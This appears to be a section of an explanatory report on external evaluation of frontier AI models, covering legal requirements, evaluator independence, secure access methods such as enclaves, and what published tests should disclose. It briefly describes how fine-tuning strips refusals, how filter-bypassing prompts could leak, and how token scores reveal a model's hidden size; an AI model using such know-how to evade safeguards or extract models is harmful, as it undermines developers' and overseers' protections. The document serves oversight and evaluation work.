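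Continuous testing may not be necessary. The AI Security Institute suggests testing whenever the risk may have risen noticeably, for example when a model in training beats the best previous scores on general benchmarks, when a released model gains a new tool or a fine-tuning service, or when outside developers find a way to improve its performance. For a buyer such as the furniture shop, the occasions after release matter most, because the shop never runs the unfinished model. Its agent could suddenly become riskier if the provider adds web browsing.

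### What the rules require

According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time, but the Code does not specify what this means in practice. Appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

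These two terms may differ in scope. In this account, the requirement of appropriate access applies to external evaluators, while the 20 days apply to all model evaluations, including those run by a company's own staff. It is therefore unclear whether a month of internal testing followed by a week for outsiders would satisfy the Code, though Charnock and colleagues read the 20 days as time that outsiders should get.

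They propose to make "appropriate" concrete by matching the Code's three standards, in that order, to their access levels, from AL1 (black-box) to AL3 (white-box). They think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, and AL3 suitable for a large jump in capabilities. This matching is their interpretation, not part of the Code, and it would let a company describe AL1, the weakest level, as best practice.

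US state law has focused more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. As signed, it sets no minimum for those evaluators' access or time. Companies including Anthropic have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly ties access to the question being tested, but developers and evaluators could still disagree about what is sufficient.

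### What deeper access could cost

Developers worry most about theft. Someone who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and the fine-tuning results described earlier show how easily they could then remove its refusals. A tester can also learn details of a model without holding its weights. If the model's last layer has *d* activations, every list of scores it computes for the next token is a weighted sum of the same *d* columns of its final matrix. A tester who collects more than *d* full lists can therefore work out *d*, one measure of the model's size, by calculating how many of the lists are linearly independent. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to recover details of this kind. They warn that an attacker with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct some of the parameters.

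Other secrets can leak without any mathematics. A tester who knows a safety filter's thresholds, or has a list of prompts that get past it, has information that attackers could use. A tester with a version of the model that never refuses could misuse it. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally pass ideas between them. METR, for example, has worked inside or alongside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

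Outside attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer that gives an evaluator a copy of its secrets has to rely on the evaluator's defences as well as its own.

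Giving testers more access also takes staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. A longer test may delay the release, or the developer may keep changing the model during the test, so that customers get a different version from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle requests and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They conclude that companies can probably manage the burden of access, but they do not estimate it in money or hours.

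There are also few people who could use deeper access well. METR and Apollo Research have each assigned six people to their embedded teams, and Axios reports that evaluators are struggling with the pace of releases and the price of computing power. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The *AuditBench* investigator illustrates her point, because it often did nothing useful with the evidence its tools produced.

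### Can an embedded tester stay independent?

Testers may come to depend more on a company as they get closer to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers firmly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In Gyges's view, METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, whereas bank supervisors have legal authority.

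METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence against the charge that it merely approves what it sees. They don't show that METR has any authority, because a company that disliked such reviews could decline to renew the arrangement. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing power and must approve the staff who take part. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

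Ajeya Cotra objects on different grounds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that the science of measuring whether humans might lose control of AI is so young that auditors have few clear claims to verify. She adds that if evaluators see the evidence privately and publish only a judgement, other researchers cannot dispute their reasoning or develop better standards. Anthropic holds that some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors, so trusted outsiders should examine it and report their conclusions.

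Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies depends on the evidence. Hardly anyone would want a developer to publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons. But much of what Anthropic withheld from METR's November assessment was apparently commercially sensitive, which is a weaker reason for secrecy when the question is whether a technology is safe. The redactions also show that deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusions harder for others to check, because more of the evidence behind them may be confidential.

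### Ways to test a model without taking it away

The simplest remedy is a restricted interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The tester sends a request, such as "fine-tune the model on these 16 examples" or "return the activations at layer 40 for this prompt". The developer's software checks that the tester has permission, carries out the request and returns only the permitted result. It also logs every request and can limit how many are made. To make the model harder to reconstruct, the software can round the numbers it returns or return only a few of them, though this makes some tests less precise.

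Developers already use interfaces like this for grey-box testing. For example, the British and American government testers described earlier could see the scores Anthropic's filters gave to messages. Interfaces that would let outsiders work with a leading commercial model's gradients and activations are still mostly a proposal.

A secure room protects information that is hard to share through an interface, such as training records and conversations with engineers. The developer vets the testers and gives them its own computers, with temporary accounts limited to the material they need. The testers work on the premises, and the developer checks their report for secrets before it leaves. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries do this routinely. The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements of late 2026 are the first large trials of this approach for AI models, and most results are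 still to come.

The drawback is that the developer may be able to watch the testers. If it sees their private test questions, it could train the next model to pass them, even unintentionally. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements have to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's.

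Confidential computing is meant to do both. It uses a processor with a sealed area, called an enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. A test might run as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program and on exactly what it may output.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the statement. If it is correct, the developer sends the key to its encrypted weights and the tester sends the key to its encrypted questions.
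4. The program runs the test inside the enclave, where neither side can see the other's material.
5. Only the agreed output leaves, and the enclave erases the rest.

Without the limit on output, a malicious program could copy the model's weights into its results. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so a program limited to one megabyte of output could copy out at most 1/200,000 of the weights. But a megabyte is enough to hold a system prompt or a filter's settings, so somebody still has to check the output.

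For frontier models, this is still closer to a proposal than to normal practice. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still need all the parties to be online at once. They also suit fixed tests much better than adaptive red-teaming. The parties can easily agree in advance on a set of questions or a probe, but a red-teamer who changes approach after every reply would need either a new agreement each time or a program flexible enough to raise the original worry about leaks. Zero-knowledge proofs, a related technique, would let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the weights. That would help verify a developer's results, but it wouldn't help testers search for flaws that nobody has thought of.

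### What a published test should disclose

Testers can describe their access without revealing what they saw, so confidentiality is seldom a good reason to leave the description out. METR's recent reviews open with a statement of what the company could redact and whether it did. Transluce plans to document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard, and Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the limits of its work. Drawing on these examples and on the experiments in earlier sections, a published test should state:

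- which version of the model the testers had, at what stage of development, and which safeguards were running;
- what they could do with it, listing features such as prefilling, token probabilities, raw reasoning, activations and fine-tuning instead of just "black-box" or "white-box";
- what they knew about the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards and the developer's own results, and how much of this they could verify;
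- whether the model had its real tools, imitation tools or none;
- how many days the test lasted, how many hours people worked, and how many queries or how much computing power they used;
- what access they asked for and did not get;
- who could veto, redact or delay the report, whether anyone did, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions;
- who paid for the work and the computing, who chose the staff, and what ties the testers have to the developer.
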